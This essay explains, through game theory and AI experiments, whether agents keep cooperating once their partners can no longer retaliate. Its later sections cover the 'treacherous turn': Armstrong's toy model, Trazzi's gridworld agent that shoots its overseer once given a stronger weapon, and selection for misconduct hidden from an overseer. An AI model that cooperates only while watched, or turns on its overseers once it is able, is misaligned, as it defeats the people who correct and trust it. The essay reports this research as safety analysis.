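# Do trained agents keep cooperating after they gain power over their partners?

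## What it means for an agent to gain power over its partners

Game theorists and AI researchers use small games to study whether an agent that cooperates with its partners would keep cooperating once they could no longer punish it for stopping. An agent is anything that chooses moves and receives payoffs, such as a person, a small neural network or a chatbot. For example, four agents might share a fishery that holds 120 tonnes of fish. The stock left after each season doubles, up to a maximum of 120 tonnes, so the four can catch 60 tonnes a season, or 15 each, indefinitely. Each may take up to 30, but if they all do, no fish are left. After they have settled on 15 each, the rules change so that one agent fishes last and without a limit. Once the others have caught their 45 tonnes, it can take all 75 that remain, and researchers can see whether it still takes only 15. *Bosses, Kings, and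 the Commons* (Borah, 2026) sets these rules for groups of language models, but with dollars instead of fish and without the change partway through.

Emptying the lake early is a mistake that harms everyone, including the agent that does it. An agent that takes 75 tonnes with seasons still to come ends up with less fish than if it had taken 15 now and 75 the next season. A shrewder agent would take 30 every season and leave the other three to cut back to 10 each if they want the lake to last. If they cannot prevent this, the agent is exploiting them, because it is using its power advantage to gain at their expense. Restraint means taking less than the new power allows, and an agent may show it out of kindness, habit or prudence.

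A well-known source of the worry behind this question is the "treacherous turn", which Nick Bostrom described in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough and pursues its own goals. Bostrom also allows for a system that behaves well without pretending, because pleasing its owner is the only way it can reach its goal until it becomes clever enough to find another. Stuart Armstrong (2016) wrote in *A toy model of the treacherous turn* that "a weak AI is motivated to cooperate whatever its true intentions are", so people who test such a system cannot treat its cooperation as a sign of safety.

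### Why agents cooperate at all

The fishery is a social dilemma: each agent gains by a move that leaves all of them worse off if they all make it. The standard small example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the conventional payoffs:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 each (R, the reward) | agent 0 (S, the sucker's payoff), partner 5 |
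| **Agent defects** | agent 5 (T, the temptation), partner 0 | 1 each (P, the punishment) |

An agent scores higher by defecting, whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. But if both defect, each gets 1, while each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) define a two-player social dilemma using the payoffs R, P, S and T. R must exceed both P and S. Twice R must exceed T + S, so that steady cooperation yields more than taking turns exploiting each other. Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The prisoner's dilemma has both. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation gives each player 4 and defecting against a cooperator gives only 3, so the only reason to defect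 is fear that the partner will. Once power is unequal, an agent that nobody can hurt can be motivated to defect only by greed, while its partners have more reason to defect out of fear.

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can use its current move to reward or punish the other player's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains. If the partner cooperates until the first defection and then always defects, an agent that defects in all three rounds of a game scores 5, 1 and 1, for a total of 7, while an agent that cooperates throughout scores 9. The partner's switch to defection is a form of retaliation, which means any move that makes an agent worse off because the agent defected. Whether the threat of retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation depends on how likely further rounds are.

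Cooperation is instrumental when an agent keeps it up to serve other aims, such as avoiding retaliation. Intrinsic cooperation would continue even when defection would benefit the agent more. An observer can't tell the two apart while the partner can retaliate, which is why researchers run experiments that remove that ability.

Unlike the two-player game, a fishery is a common-pool resource, a shared stock that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, give pastures, irrigation systems and fresh water as other examples. Abstract models of such resources predict a "tragedy of the commons", in which self-interested users generally fail to settle on an outcome that is good for the group. Retaliation is clumsy in a fishery because a fisher who answers a greedy neighbour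 by overfishing also hurts the two who did nothing.

### Stronger actions, exits and immunity

A power advantage is a lasting difference in what agents can do to each other. A weapon that everyone carries doesn't count.

The plainest way for an agent to gain power over a partner is to acquire a stronger action. In Armstrong's story, an agent called L collects crystals for a shopkeeper, S, who pays it in hearts from a machine. L would do better to seize the machine, but a wall of ice blocks the way and S has a button that kills L. The map also contains a bow whose arrows break ice and kill shopkeepers. S cannot simply forbid L to take the bow, because L needs it to reach crystals that are also behind ice. Once L has the bow, it can kill S, which it could not do before. An agent that can fish without a limit has the same kind of advantage.

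An exit option is the ability to stop dealing with a partner or group and take another payoff instead. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma can leave and earn 2 a round elsewhere. It defects once, collects 5, and leaves before its partner can retaliate. Its running total is then 5, 7, 9, 11, against 3, 6, 9, 12 for a cooperator, so it falls behind only in the fourth round. Without the exit, it would fall behind in the third. If it could earn 3 a round elsewhere, it would stay ahead for good.

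An agent is immune when no partner's move can lower its payoff below what it gets from cooperation. Changing one number in the table, so that one player gets 3 when both defect, makes that player immune. Its partner can still retaliate by defecting, which lowers its payoff from 5 to 3, but 3 is also what it gets when both cooperate.

An agent can have one of these advantages without the others. L still faces the kill button while it holds the bow, and becomes immune only by shooting first. The fisher who goes last and has no limit isn't immune either. The three others can land 30 tonnes each before it moves, which leaves it 30 of the 120. If it spares those, they double to 60, and the others can take all 60 the next season. Something like this happened in Borah's simulation when Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash played all four parts. The three subordinates took more than a sustainable share on every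 move, while the "king", the agent that the rules made dominant, did so in one round out of twelve.

The reverse also occurs, as when a member of a group is exempt from its fines but has only the same moves as everyone else. Such an agent can't seize anything, and its only advantage is that the others can't fine it.

### Two meanings of "trained"

Some of the agents in these experiments learned whether to cooperate by playing the game. They used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of long-term reward. Each of Leibo and colleagues' agents, for example, estimates how much reward every available action will bring in the long run, given what it can see. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally takes a random one. After each step, it moves its estimate for the action it took slightly towards the reward it received plus the most reward it expects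 to get from there.

In the game Gathering, two such agents collected apples and could fire a beam at each other. Two hits removed a player temporarily, but firing earned no reward directly. After 40 million steps, agents trained with scarce apples fired often, while those trained with plentiful apples fired less. The latter had no rule against firing, but had learned in conditions where it gained them little.

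Borah's language-model agents are ordinary chatbots that act on a prompt setting out the agent's role, the rules and the formula for its payoff. Each round adds the current size of the stock, the number of rounds left and a summary of what has happened, and the model replies with some reasoning and a number. It learns nothing from round to round beyond what is in the text. Any inclination to cooperate comes from its general training on human writing and from the later stage in which developers shape how the model behaves.

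Results may not carry over between agents that learned in the game and chatbots, and the first reason is the payoff. Training increased the payoff of an agent that learned in the game, whereas a chatbot reads the payoff as a formula in a text and may or may not treat it as its purpose. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on this. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability that the experimenters set.

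At a probability of zero, every unit a player contributes is lost. Four of the five models tested contributed anyway. Several models correctly identified which course had the higher expected payoff at different levels of risk, but their contributions hardly changed.

By the definition above, this looks like intrinsic cooperation, since the models kept cooperating where defection paid more, but it is fragile. The standard prompt stated that the group "must" reach the target and never gave the individual player's goal. When Huynh and colleagues added that only the player's own cash mattered, most of the models contributed less at zero risk. Neutral wording alone did not have this effect. So a chatbot that holds back after gaining power may be following a habit that never depended on retaliation, and one that grabs more for itself may be acting on its interpretation of the prompt.

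The agents that learned in the game have a different weakness. Their estimates come from experience, and an agent that has never held a weapon has no experience of what one is worth. Its first actions with a weapon are guesses based on other situations. The new payoffs will change its behavior if it keeps learning, but not if the experimenters have frozen it. A report that such an agent "kept cooperating" therefore means little unless we know whether it was still learning.

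Some agents are of both sorts. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reward to train language models with cooperative habits in three two-player dilemmas. One was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models could not rely on what they had read about it. When each agent learned to raise its own reward, every model they trained became greedy, much as small networks trained from scratch had in earlier work. Some of the trained agents then exploited GPT-OSS-120B, an overly trusting open model from OpenAI that had not had this training. A second training method, which takes the partner's gains into account, produced agents that cooperate and also punish greed.

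Agents given ordinary reward training in the game lost their general tendency to behave well. But both players could retaliate in all three games, so it is still unclear how either kind of trained agent would treat a partner who couldn't.

### One agent before and after, or two sets of groups

The opening story contains a mid-run switch, in which the same agent plays first without the advantage and then with it. Armstrong's story also contains one, because L finds the bow along the way. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces a line of experiments back to Armstrong's story through Michaël Trazzi's gridworld version, in which a learning agent moves step by step across a map of squares. A mid-run switch comes closest to what Bostrom described, because the treacherous turn is a change in one agent. If the agent's conduct changes when it gains power,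 but does not change at the same point in matching runs where it gains none, the power is probably the cause.

Without those matching runs, the timing of a change in behavior can mislead. Agents in a game of known length have reason to defect at the very end, when nobody has time to retaliate, and researchers would wrongly attribute that defection to a weapon introduced in round 11 of 12. Learning agents also change with practice. And an agent that knows the switch is coming may behave well beforehand because it knows.

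Borah instead compared groups whose members were equal throughout with groups that had a dominant member from the first round. All the groups played under the same twelve-round limit, so the limit alone can't explain a difference between the two sets. The comparison shows how unequal power affects a group, but not whether an agent stops cooperating after it gains power, because the dominant member was never an equal. It also doesn't show by itself who caused the damage, because the subordinates know from the start whom they are dealing with and may adjust their fishing in response.

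The gap between the designs is narrower for language models than for people, because copies of the same model can be put in both kinds of group, which is close to watching one agent in two positions. But the king and its partners still have no shared past, since the king's prompt has no record of a season in which it fished as one of four equals. The same is true of the human experiment on which Borah modelled the simulation, by the economists James Cox and James Walker and the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2011). They put 280 people into groups of four, and each group played only once, so no king had ever been the equal of the people who moved first.

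## Why cooperation can depend on a partner's power to retaliate

Suppose a player cares only about its own score, and its partner responds to the first defection by defecting forever, a strategy called a grim trigger. Whether the player does better by cooperating depends on how much later rounds count. The discount factor, d, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1. A payoff in the next round is worth d times the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds from now is worth d² times as much, and so on. The discount can represent impatience or the chance that the game stops. If the game has a one in ten chance of stopping after every round, d is 0.9.

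### The patience that cooperation requires

With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), a player that always cooperates gets 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − d). A player that defects gets 5 once. Its partner then defects in every round, and the best it can do is defect too, for 1 a round. Cooperation pays at least as well if

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d),

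which rearranges to

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what the player gains today by defecting, and the bottom is the difference between the payoff from that round and the payoff from a punished round. Here the fraction is 2/4, so d must be at least 0.5. The online chapter *Repeated Games* gives the same figure for these payoffs. At d = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and defection 14, but at d = 0.3 cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection 5.4.

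Permanent punishment is the harshest response available, so it gives cooperation the best chance. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of course notes from Northwestern University, also considers a partner who forgives after a few rounds. Cooperation then requires d to be at least 0.62 with two rounds of punishment and 0.54 with three. (The notes use different payoffs from those used here, but the thresholds are the same.) The derivation also assumes that nobody knows which round will be the last. If the players do know, they usually defect in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

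Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium: neither can gain by changing alone. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. They used the data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round of a game whose threshold works out at one third:

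| Chance of another round | First game played | Fifteenth game played |
|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 81% |

Experienced players responded strongly to how long the game was likely to last, but beginners hardly did. Still, a fifth of the experienced players cooperated when, in theory, a selfish player should defect, and half defected when the chance of another round was 0.5, even though cooperation could have been sustained.

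### How power raises the threshold

If one player has a power advantage and still gets P′ in each round while its partner punishes it, the condition for cooperation becomes d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P′), or 2/(5 − P′). If P′ is 2, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 2/3. If P′ is 3, it rises to 1, and no amount of patience is enough, because d is always below 1. The player then gets as much per round under punishment as it would from mutual cooperation, so it keeps the extra 2 it gained from its first defection.

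An exit option raises P′ to whatever the agent can earn elsewhere, which may be more than 3 if it can find a new partner and defect again. The agent is immune when P′ is at least 3. A stronger action raises P′ if it lets the agent take by force what its partner used to hand over. In Armstrong's story of the shopkeeper and the bow, L's P′ is zero while S can press the kill button, and rises to everything the heart machine produces once L has shot S.

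A stronger action may also raise T, the gain from the first defection. If T rises from 5 to 9 while P′ stays at 1, the threshold becomes 6/8, or 0.75. So cooperation can become harder to sustain even when the partner punishes the agent as severely as before.

P′ is an example of a minmax payoff, the lowest payoff that a partner can force on a player who responds as well as it can. According to the "folk theorem" in the Northwestern notes, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff. When P′ is 3, steady mutual cooperation does not meet this condition, because it gives the strong player exactly 3.

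An arrangement in which the immune player cooperates only part of the time can still hold. Suppose the weak player cooperates in every round and the immune player in every second round. The immune player then averages 4 and the weak one 1.5, while constant defection would give them 3 and 1. At d = 0.9, neither gains by breaking this arrangement if the other would respond with permanent defection. An immune agent with no concern for its partner may therefore still cooperate half the time. It exploits its partner, but taking more would lose it the partner's contributions. Experimenters who expect a selfish agent to stop cooperating completely once it is immune could mistake this partial cooperation for kindness.

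### A player that also values its partner's payoff

So far the player has cared only about its own score. Suppose it now adds w times its partner's score, where w = 1 means that it values both scores equally. If the partner cannot retaliate and cooperates whatever the player does, cooperation is worth 3 + 3w to the player, and defection is worth 5 because the partner gets nothing. The player therefore cooperates if 3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3. In general, it cooperates if w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

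A player with a smaller w still needs some threat of retaliation to cooperate, but less. With w = 0.2, it values a cooperative round at 3.6, a successful defection at 5, and a punished round at P′ + 0.2. The table gives the lowest discount factor at which each player cooperates with a grim-trigger partner.

| P′, the strong player's payoff while punished | w = 0 (instrumental) | w = 0.2 (mixed) | w = 2/3 or more (intrinsic) |
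|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 | any |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | any |
| 3 | none is enough | 0.78 | any |
| 4 | none is enough | none is enough | any |

For example, three agents with d = 0.6 all cooperate when P′ is 1. When P′ rises to 2, the instrumental cooperator stops and the other two continue. When P′ reaches 3, the mixed cooperator stops as well.

These differences may not show when agents are patient. At d = 0.9, the instrumental cooperator also keeps cooperating when P′ is 2, so continued cooperation after a small gain in power is weak evidence about motive. Steady cooperation rules out pure self-interest only if P′ is at least 3 and the agent has understood what its new position allows.

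Even an agent that passes this test may give way to a larger temptation. If a weapon raises T to 9, a player that faces no retaliation needs a w of 2 to keep cooperating, which means valuing its partner's payoff twice as much as its own. An agent that values both payoffs equally would defect, because defecting earns it 9, while cooperating earns the two players only 6 in total. An agent that follows a rule against defecting would keep cooperating. Both agents count as intrinsic cooperators at the usual payoffs, and their behavior differs only when the temptation is larger.

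Concern for a partner can also mean disliking unequal results, which works badly when the agents themselves are unequal. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) studied learning agents whose rewards include a term for fairness. When the agents were unequal, existing methods pushed them towards equal raw scores, which gave them a reason to defect. Agents cooperated sooner after three changes, one of which was to judge each agent's reward against the range of rewards it could get. So a stronger agent may defect because its training rewarded the wrong kind of fairness, even if it still cares about its partner.

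### When both sides see the shift coming

Cooperation can also break down before the strong player gains power if its partner knows the shift is coming, and the partner may be the first to stop cooperating.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon analyzes this problem for two states, A and B, that divide something of value in every period. No higher authority can enforce an agreement between them. War is costly, so there is always some division that both would prefer to fighting, but A is growing stronger.

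Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in each period and d is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. The winner of a war takes everything from then on, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. A would win with probability 0.5 today and 0.8 from the next period onwards. Once A is stronger, it can demand 0.9 of each period's value. B will accept the remaining 0.1 per period because it is worth 1 in total, which equals B's expected payoff from war (0.2 × 10 − 1).

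Today, however, B can expect 4 from a war (0.5 × 10 − 1). If B stays at peace, the most A can offer it is all of this period's value and then 0.1 a period, worth 1.9 in total. B therefore attacks, although an even split forever would have given each of them 5. A would gladly promise that split, but B wouldn't believe it, because both know that A will do better by demanding more once its chance of winning has risen.

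Neither A nor B is mistaken about the other's strength or motives, and A need not be unusually greedy. Fearon writes that a declining state, like B, attacks because "it fears the peace it will have to accept", not because it fears a later attack. An agent in B's position may look aggressive or untrusting when it has only worked out what its partner will be able to do next.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a more general condition by comparing the size of the shift in power with the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, each side could secure 4 out of a total of 10 by fighting now, so the surplus is 2. A could secure 7 by fighting in the next period, which is worth 6.3 today, or 2.3 more than it can secure now. This exceeds the surplus, so no promise that A would have reason to keep can satisfy B. If A's chance of winning rose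 only to 0.6, the shift would be 0.5, and such a promise might be enough. Large, rapid shifts are dangerous, and an experiment creates one when it hands one agent a weapon between two rounds.

Fearon's historical cases are less clear-cut than his model. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some small islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to press for more. A war with heavy losses followed. In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Fearon thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war, but he doubts that it caused the war by itself. He points out that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his argument to states racing to build superintelligent AI, and argues that there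 is a significant risk that one will attack before a rival builds it.

Fearon's gunslingers are closer to an agent with a bow. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to an open gunfight. A long future doesn't help them keep the peace, because a dead player can't retaliate. The threshold assumes that the victim of a defection can still punish it. A weapon that removes the partner breaks that assumption, and the partner has as much reason to shoot first.

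The prisoner's dilemma has a milder version of this problem. Suppose both players know that one of them will become immune after round 10, and they expect only defection from then on. Round 10 is effectively the last round, so both defect in it, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in round 9 and every earlier round. The weaker player may well be the first to act on this reasoning, and something similar might explain subordinates that grab first in resource simulations. To see how an agent treats a partner who trusts it, an experimenter has to keep the shift in power secret from both of them.

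### Unequal partners in an evolving population

Players in these models choose their actions by calculation. *Power asymmetry destabilizes reciprocal cooperation in social dilemmas* (Colnaghi, Santos and colleagues, 2025) instead models competing strategies, where those with higher payoffs become more common. It uses a donation game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can give up an amount c of its own payoff to benefit its partner. The partner receives (1 + α)b from a high-power player or (1 − α)b from a low-power one, where α is 0 when the players are equal and approaches 1 as they become more unequal. Two cooperators produce a total benefit of 2b however unequal they are.

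Power here means the ability to do more for a partner, or to withhold more, so it is the powerful player who gives the most and gets the least back. Players follow one of two strategies. Tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, and the other strategy always defects. If high and low power are permanent traits, cooperation between unequals is stable only when the chance of another round is greater than

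c/((1 − α)b).

With b = 1 and c = 0.4, that chance must exceed 0.4 between equals and 0.8 when α is 0.5. When α reaches 0.6, the threshold is 1, so cooperation can't last.

This is the same formula as (T − R)/(T − P), applied to the high-power player, for whom T is (1 − α)b, R is (1 − α)b − c, and P is 0. Inequality lowers R but does not change P, so the strong player loses little if the partner stops cooperating. A partner's threat can therefore weaken either because punishment has become bearable or because cooperation has become less valuable.

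Colnaghi and colleagues then let power vary from one encounter to the next. Half of a player's encounters are with equals, a quarter with someone weaker and a quarter with someone stronger, and a strategy may treat the three cases differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, strategies that ignore power beat those that respond to it, except within a narrow range of conditions. Players end up either using tit-for-tat with everyone or defecting against everyone, depending on how likely another round is.

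The outcome is different in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift and either can clear the road for both by digging. Each would rather the other did the work, but digging alone is better than staying stuck, at least when they have equal power. With b = 1, c = 0.4 and α = 0.5, a low-power driver who digs alone gains 0.7, because a clear road is worth 1.5 and doing all the digging costs 0.8. If the low-power driver digs, the high-power driver gains 0.5 by staying in the car and only 0.1 by helping.

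Here, cooperating with equals and superiors but defecting against weaker partners does best when another round is fairly unlikely. As another round becomes more likely, tit-for-tat with everyone does better. A weak player in a snowdrift game has no good way to retaliate, because refusing to dig leaves it stuck too, so the stronger partner can take advantage even without a weapon or a way to leave. Subordinates who must cut their own catch to save a fishery are in a similar position.

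Average cooperation falls as α rises in both games. This is evidence against the idea that inequality itself makes partners work together better, but the result covers only one kind of power. Nobody in the model can seize anything, leave, or escape a punishment that applies to others. Colnaghi and colleagues cite experiments in which unequal power to punish increased cooperation in one version of the prisoner's dilemma but not in the standard one. Their model also leaves out most of the strategies that other researchers study, including forgiving forms of tit-for-tat.

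Strong agents in this model defect more because selection favours strategies with higher payoffs. Gaining power doesn't make any of them crueller. The model can't show whether an agent with some concern for its partner would keep that concern after gaining power.

### Hume's creatures of inferior strength

David Hume asked a version of the same question in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among us who were so weak in body and mind that they were "incapable of all resistance" and could never make us feel their resentment. Hume thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will. Only our compassion and kindness would restrain us.

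Hume sees justice as a set of rules that people keep because everyone gains from them, and he thinks we would gain nothing by keeping them towards creatures who can't hurt us. In the terms above, P′ has passed the point where retaliation matters, so the creatures' treatment depends entirely on w. In the same section, Hume also finds rules of justice unnecessary in the opposite case, where everyone cares as much about others as about themselves (w = 1).

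Hume was not confident that kindness would last. Europeans, he wrote, were tempted to imagine themselves in this position towards the native peoples of America, and threw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The table above holds w fixed as P′ rises, but Hume's example suggests that w may change. If concern for a partner shrinks as power over the partner grows, even an agent that began with a w above 2/3 may start to exploit.

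One reply is that others can retaliate on behalf of the weak. Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, discusses a game that the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf adapted from Sugden's own work. In each period one worker, chosen at random, falls sick, and the others decide whether to help by contributing. Anyone who fails to help a worker in good standing loses their own good standing, and gets no help if they fall sick before they have made up for it. The group can also include a few people who can never contribute but always count as in good standing. If a selfish worker refuses to help one of them, that person can't retaliate, but the rest of the group will refuse to help the selfish worker. As long as there aren't too many people who can't contribute, and the game is likely enough to go on, helping them is in everyone's interest.

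Sugden accepts the mathematics but doubts that it makes the arrangement mutually advantageous. Two people would never agree to it if only one of them could help the other. He thinks it more likely that healthy workers first set up the scheme for one another and then included the others out of humanity, after which self-interest was enough to keep everyone to the rule. On either account, the weak are safe only while the strong still need something from one another. The reply holds for an agent that gains power over one partner in a larger group, but it does not hold if the agent becomes immune to the whole group at once.

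## Agents given a stronger action partway through a run

The main experiments in which an agent gains a weapon during play are based on Armstrong's story of L and the shopkeeper. The story has only two characters, so nobody is left to punish L after it shoots the shopkeeper. Armstrong wrote it after Jaan Tallinn, who funds AI safety research, suggested making toy models of common arguments about AI so that people could examine the arguments without loaded words such as "consciousness".

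### What a betrayal requires

Without the ice and the kill button, L would take hearts, and the shopkeeper would get no crystals but would be unharmed. Armstrong argues that precautions make misbehavior harder but also make its consequences worse, because with them in place L must kill the shopkeeper to get to the machine.

Besides having the bow, L must know what the bow can do and want the machine more than it wants to please the shopkeeper. The shopkeeper must be unaware of all this, and L must know that, or L would expect the shopkeeper to press the kill button. On a small map, the shopkeeper can protect itself with one rule, such as killing L whenever it brings the bow within range. Armstrong doubts that such rules would work in a richer world, where L might use many tricks to get crystals and the shopkeeper might be unable to tell which of them could also kill the shopkeeper.

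L could become deceptive without setting out to deceive. Armstrong supposes that the shopkeeper copies the versions of L that please it most, with small random changes in each copy. Perhaps being slightly rude to other characters gets crystals faster, but the shopkeeper resets any L that is visibly rude. The most successful versions will then be rude in ways the shopkeeper can't detect. Over time, this selects for better concealment, which can also hide more dangerous aims. The shopkeeper would still catch a version that became dangerous before it became good at hiding.

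### Trazzi's gridworld

In 2018 Michaël Trazzi turned part of this story into a game that a learning agent could play. The map is six squares by four, and each run lasts 200 steps. At each step L can move or shoot in one of four directions. It has a bow from the start, because the crystal is behind ice. For the first 100 steps, an arrow aimed at the shopkeeper kills it only half the time. Then L receives a "bow of light", which never fails. Whenever L picks up a heart, the map resets, with the shopkeeper alive again.

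| What L does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Picks up a heart | +1 |
| Shoots at nothing, or tries to leave the map | −1 |
| Shoots at the shopkeeper, who survives | −10 |
| Uses the heart machine while the shopkeeper is alive | −100 |
| Anything else | −0.1 |

When L shoots at the shopkeeper with the ordinary bow, it has a half chance of getting a heart worth 1 and a half chance of missing and getting a penalty of 10, so it loses 4.5 on average. If L kept shooting until it hit, it would miss once on average, for a penalty of 10 per heart. The bow of light removes the penalty, so killing the shopkeeper becomes a quicker way to get the next heart.

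The penalty for a failed shot comes immediately, so patience matters much less here than in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The shopkeeper also takes no actions, so it can't grow afraid of L or strike first, as Fearon's declining state would. In Trazzi's program it is a tile that arrows can destroy, like the ice, and the penalties replace its kill button.

Trazzi trained L with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of future reward for every action in every situation. During the first 1,000 episodes, L learned to trade crystals for hearts and gradually discovered that it could kill the shopkeeper. After 2,000 episodes, it delivered crystals for the first 100 steps of each run. Once it had the bow of light, it killed the shopkeeper every time and took hearts from the machine.

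In the first half, L delivers crystals only because shooting loses more than it gains, and it would have the same reason to do so if the bow never improved. It isn't waiting for a better weapon, because it can't anticipate one. The program gives it a single number that encodes its position, the state of the crystal and heart, which tiles are still standing, and whether it has the bow of light, but not how many steps have passed.

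### Did the agent foresee anything?

One reader of Trazzi's announcement objected that this was not a treacherous turn, because the agent in Bostrom's scenario predicts the results of betrayal before it does anything openly hostile. L had instead learned from practice, with the bow of light available for 100 steps of every episode, or about 200,000 steps by the 2,000th episode. The reader thought L better fit a rival prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the "sordid stumble", which holds that an AI with bad values will reveal them before it is able to deceive anyone.

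Trazzi agreed, and had already written that L did not model the shopkeeper or conceal its intentions. He replied that an agent can foresee the result of a betrayal only if it already knows what overseers are likely to punish. An agent that hasn't learned this from experience has to get it elsewhere, perhaps from books or Wikipedia, and Trazzi had no way to build that into the game.

Another, more generous reader suggested treating the first 1,999 episodes as imagined by L and only the last as real. An agent with a good enough model of the world could rehearse a betrayal this way, but it would have to cope with differences between the rehearsal and reality. L never faced any because it practised on the same map every time.

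Another suggestion was to let L grow stronger gradually. Trazzi expected a sudden change even then, because at any level of strength either killing the shopkeeper or delivering crystals earns more reward. The rewards in the table support this. If an arrow kills with probability p, the average gain from a shot is p − 10(1 − p), ignoring the small penalty for each step. That is −4.5 when p is 0.5, −1.2 when p is 0.8 and −0.1 when p is 0.9. It becomes positive only when p exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, and the true threshold is a little higher because L can also earn the heart without killing the shopkeeper. So an L whose aim slowly improved would behave just as well at 0.9 as at 0.5, and the shopkeeper would get no early warning.

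### Neural networks that never found the betrayal

In *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chace Ashcraft and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University re-examined Trazzi's agent and found that it had memorised one sequence of actions for one map. Any change, such as a different starting square, made it fail completely. This counts against the idea that its training was like mental rehearsal, since an agent that understood the plan could have carried it out from a neighbouring square.

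Ashcraft and colleagues then tried deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table of estimates. A network can learn more flexible behavior, but theirs struggled to find any solution on Trazzi's map. They suggest possible reasons: the map never varied, the rewards covered too wide a range, and important events were rare. The small penalty for every step may also have hampered the networks, although it tends to help older methods explore.

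A revised version of the game placed L, the crystal, the ice, the hole and the heart at random in each run, and its rewards let an L with the bow of light earn more by killing the shopkeeper than by delivering crystals. The networks still never learned to switch to killing the shopkeeper. Once an agent had learned to deliver crystals, it stopped exploring and kept delivering them, even when it had the bow of light.

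These agents kept cooperating, in the literal sense, after they gained power, even though defecting would have brought them more reward. They had never discovered how much reward the stronger action could bring, so their cooperation did not come from kindness or prudence.

A rough calculation shows how easily that can happen. Suppose L must take five specific actions in a row to kill the shopkeeper and reach a heart, and has eight actions available at each step. An untrained agent acting at random will get all five right about once in 33,000 attempts. Suppose a trained agent instead follows its crystal routine and picks a random action only one time in twenty. If the routine never calls for the required action at any of the five steps, the agent has a 1 in 160 chance of taking each one and about a 1 in 100 billion chance of taking all five. The first four actions earn nothing, so the agent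 gets no reward for completing only part of the sequence.

Ashcraft and colleagues got agents to switch from cooperation to betrayal, but only by training them to do so. They rewarded two agents only for delivering crystals in runs without the bow of light, and only for killing the shopkeeper and taking hearts in runs with it. A third agent learned by imitating a scripted player. They tested each agent, and the script itself, in three sets of 100 runs. The table shows how often each left the shopkeeper alone while it lacked the bow and shot at the shopkeeper after getting it.

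| Agent | Never has the bow of light | Has it throughout | Receives it partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by reward | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Trained by reward, starting only where killing pays more | 100% | 97% | 75% |
| Trained by imitation | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| Scripted player | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column covers runs in which agents received the bow of light partway through. This was new to the two agents trained by reward, which in training had the bow either from the first step or not at all. They still usually switched to shooting at the shopkeeper. No agent did so in the comparison runs, where they never received the bow, so getting it clearly triggered the change.

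An observer who had seen only the unarmed runs would have found nothing wrong with any of these agents. An observer could also mistake a failed switch for restraint. The switch failed in 12% of runs for one agent and 25% for another. In those runs the agents probably left the shopkeeper alone after they received the bow, since neither had shot at it in 100 unarmed runs. Training had rewarded them only for killing in that position, so they were more likely bad at changing course mid-run than showing restraint.

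Agents had a large incentive to use the weapon, which more than doubled the rate at which the scripted player collected hearts. The scripted player needed about 11 steps per heart when it delivered crystals and fewer than 5 when it killed the shopkeeper.

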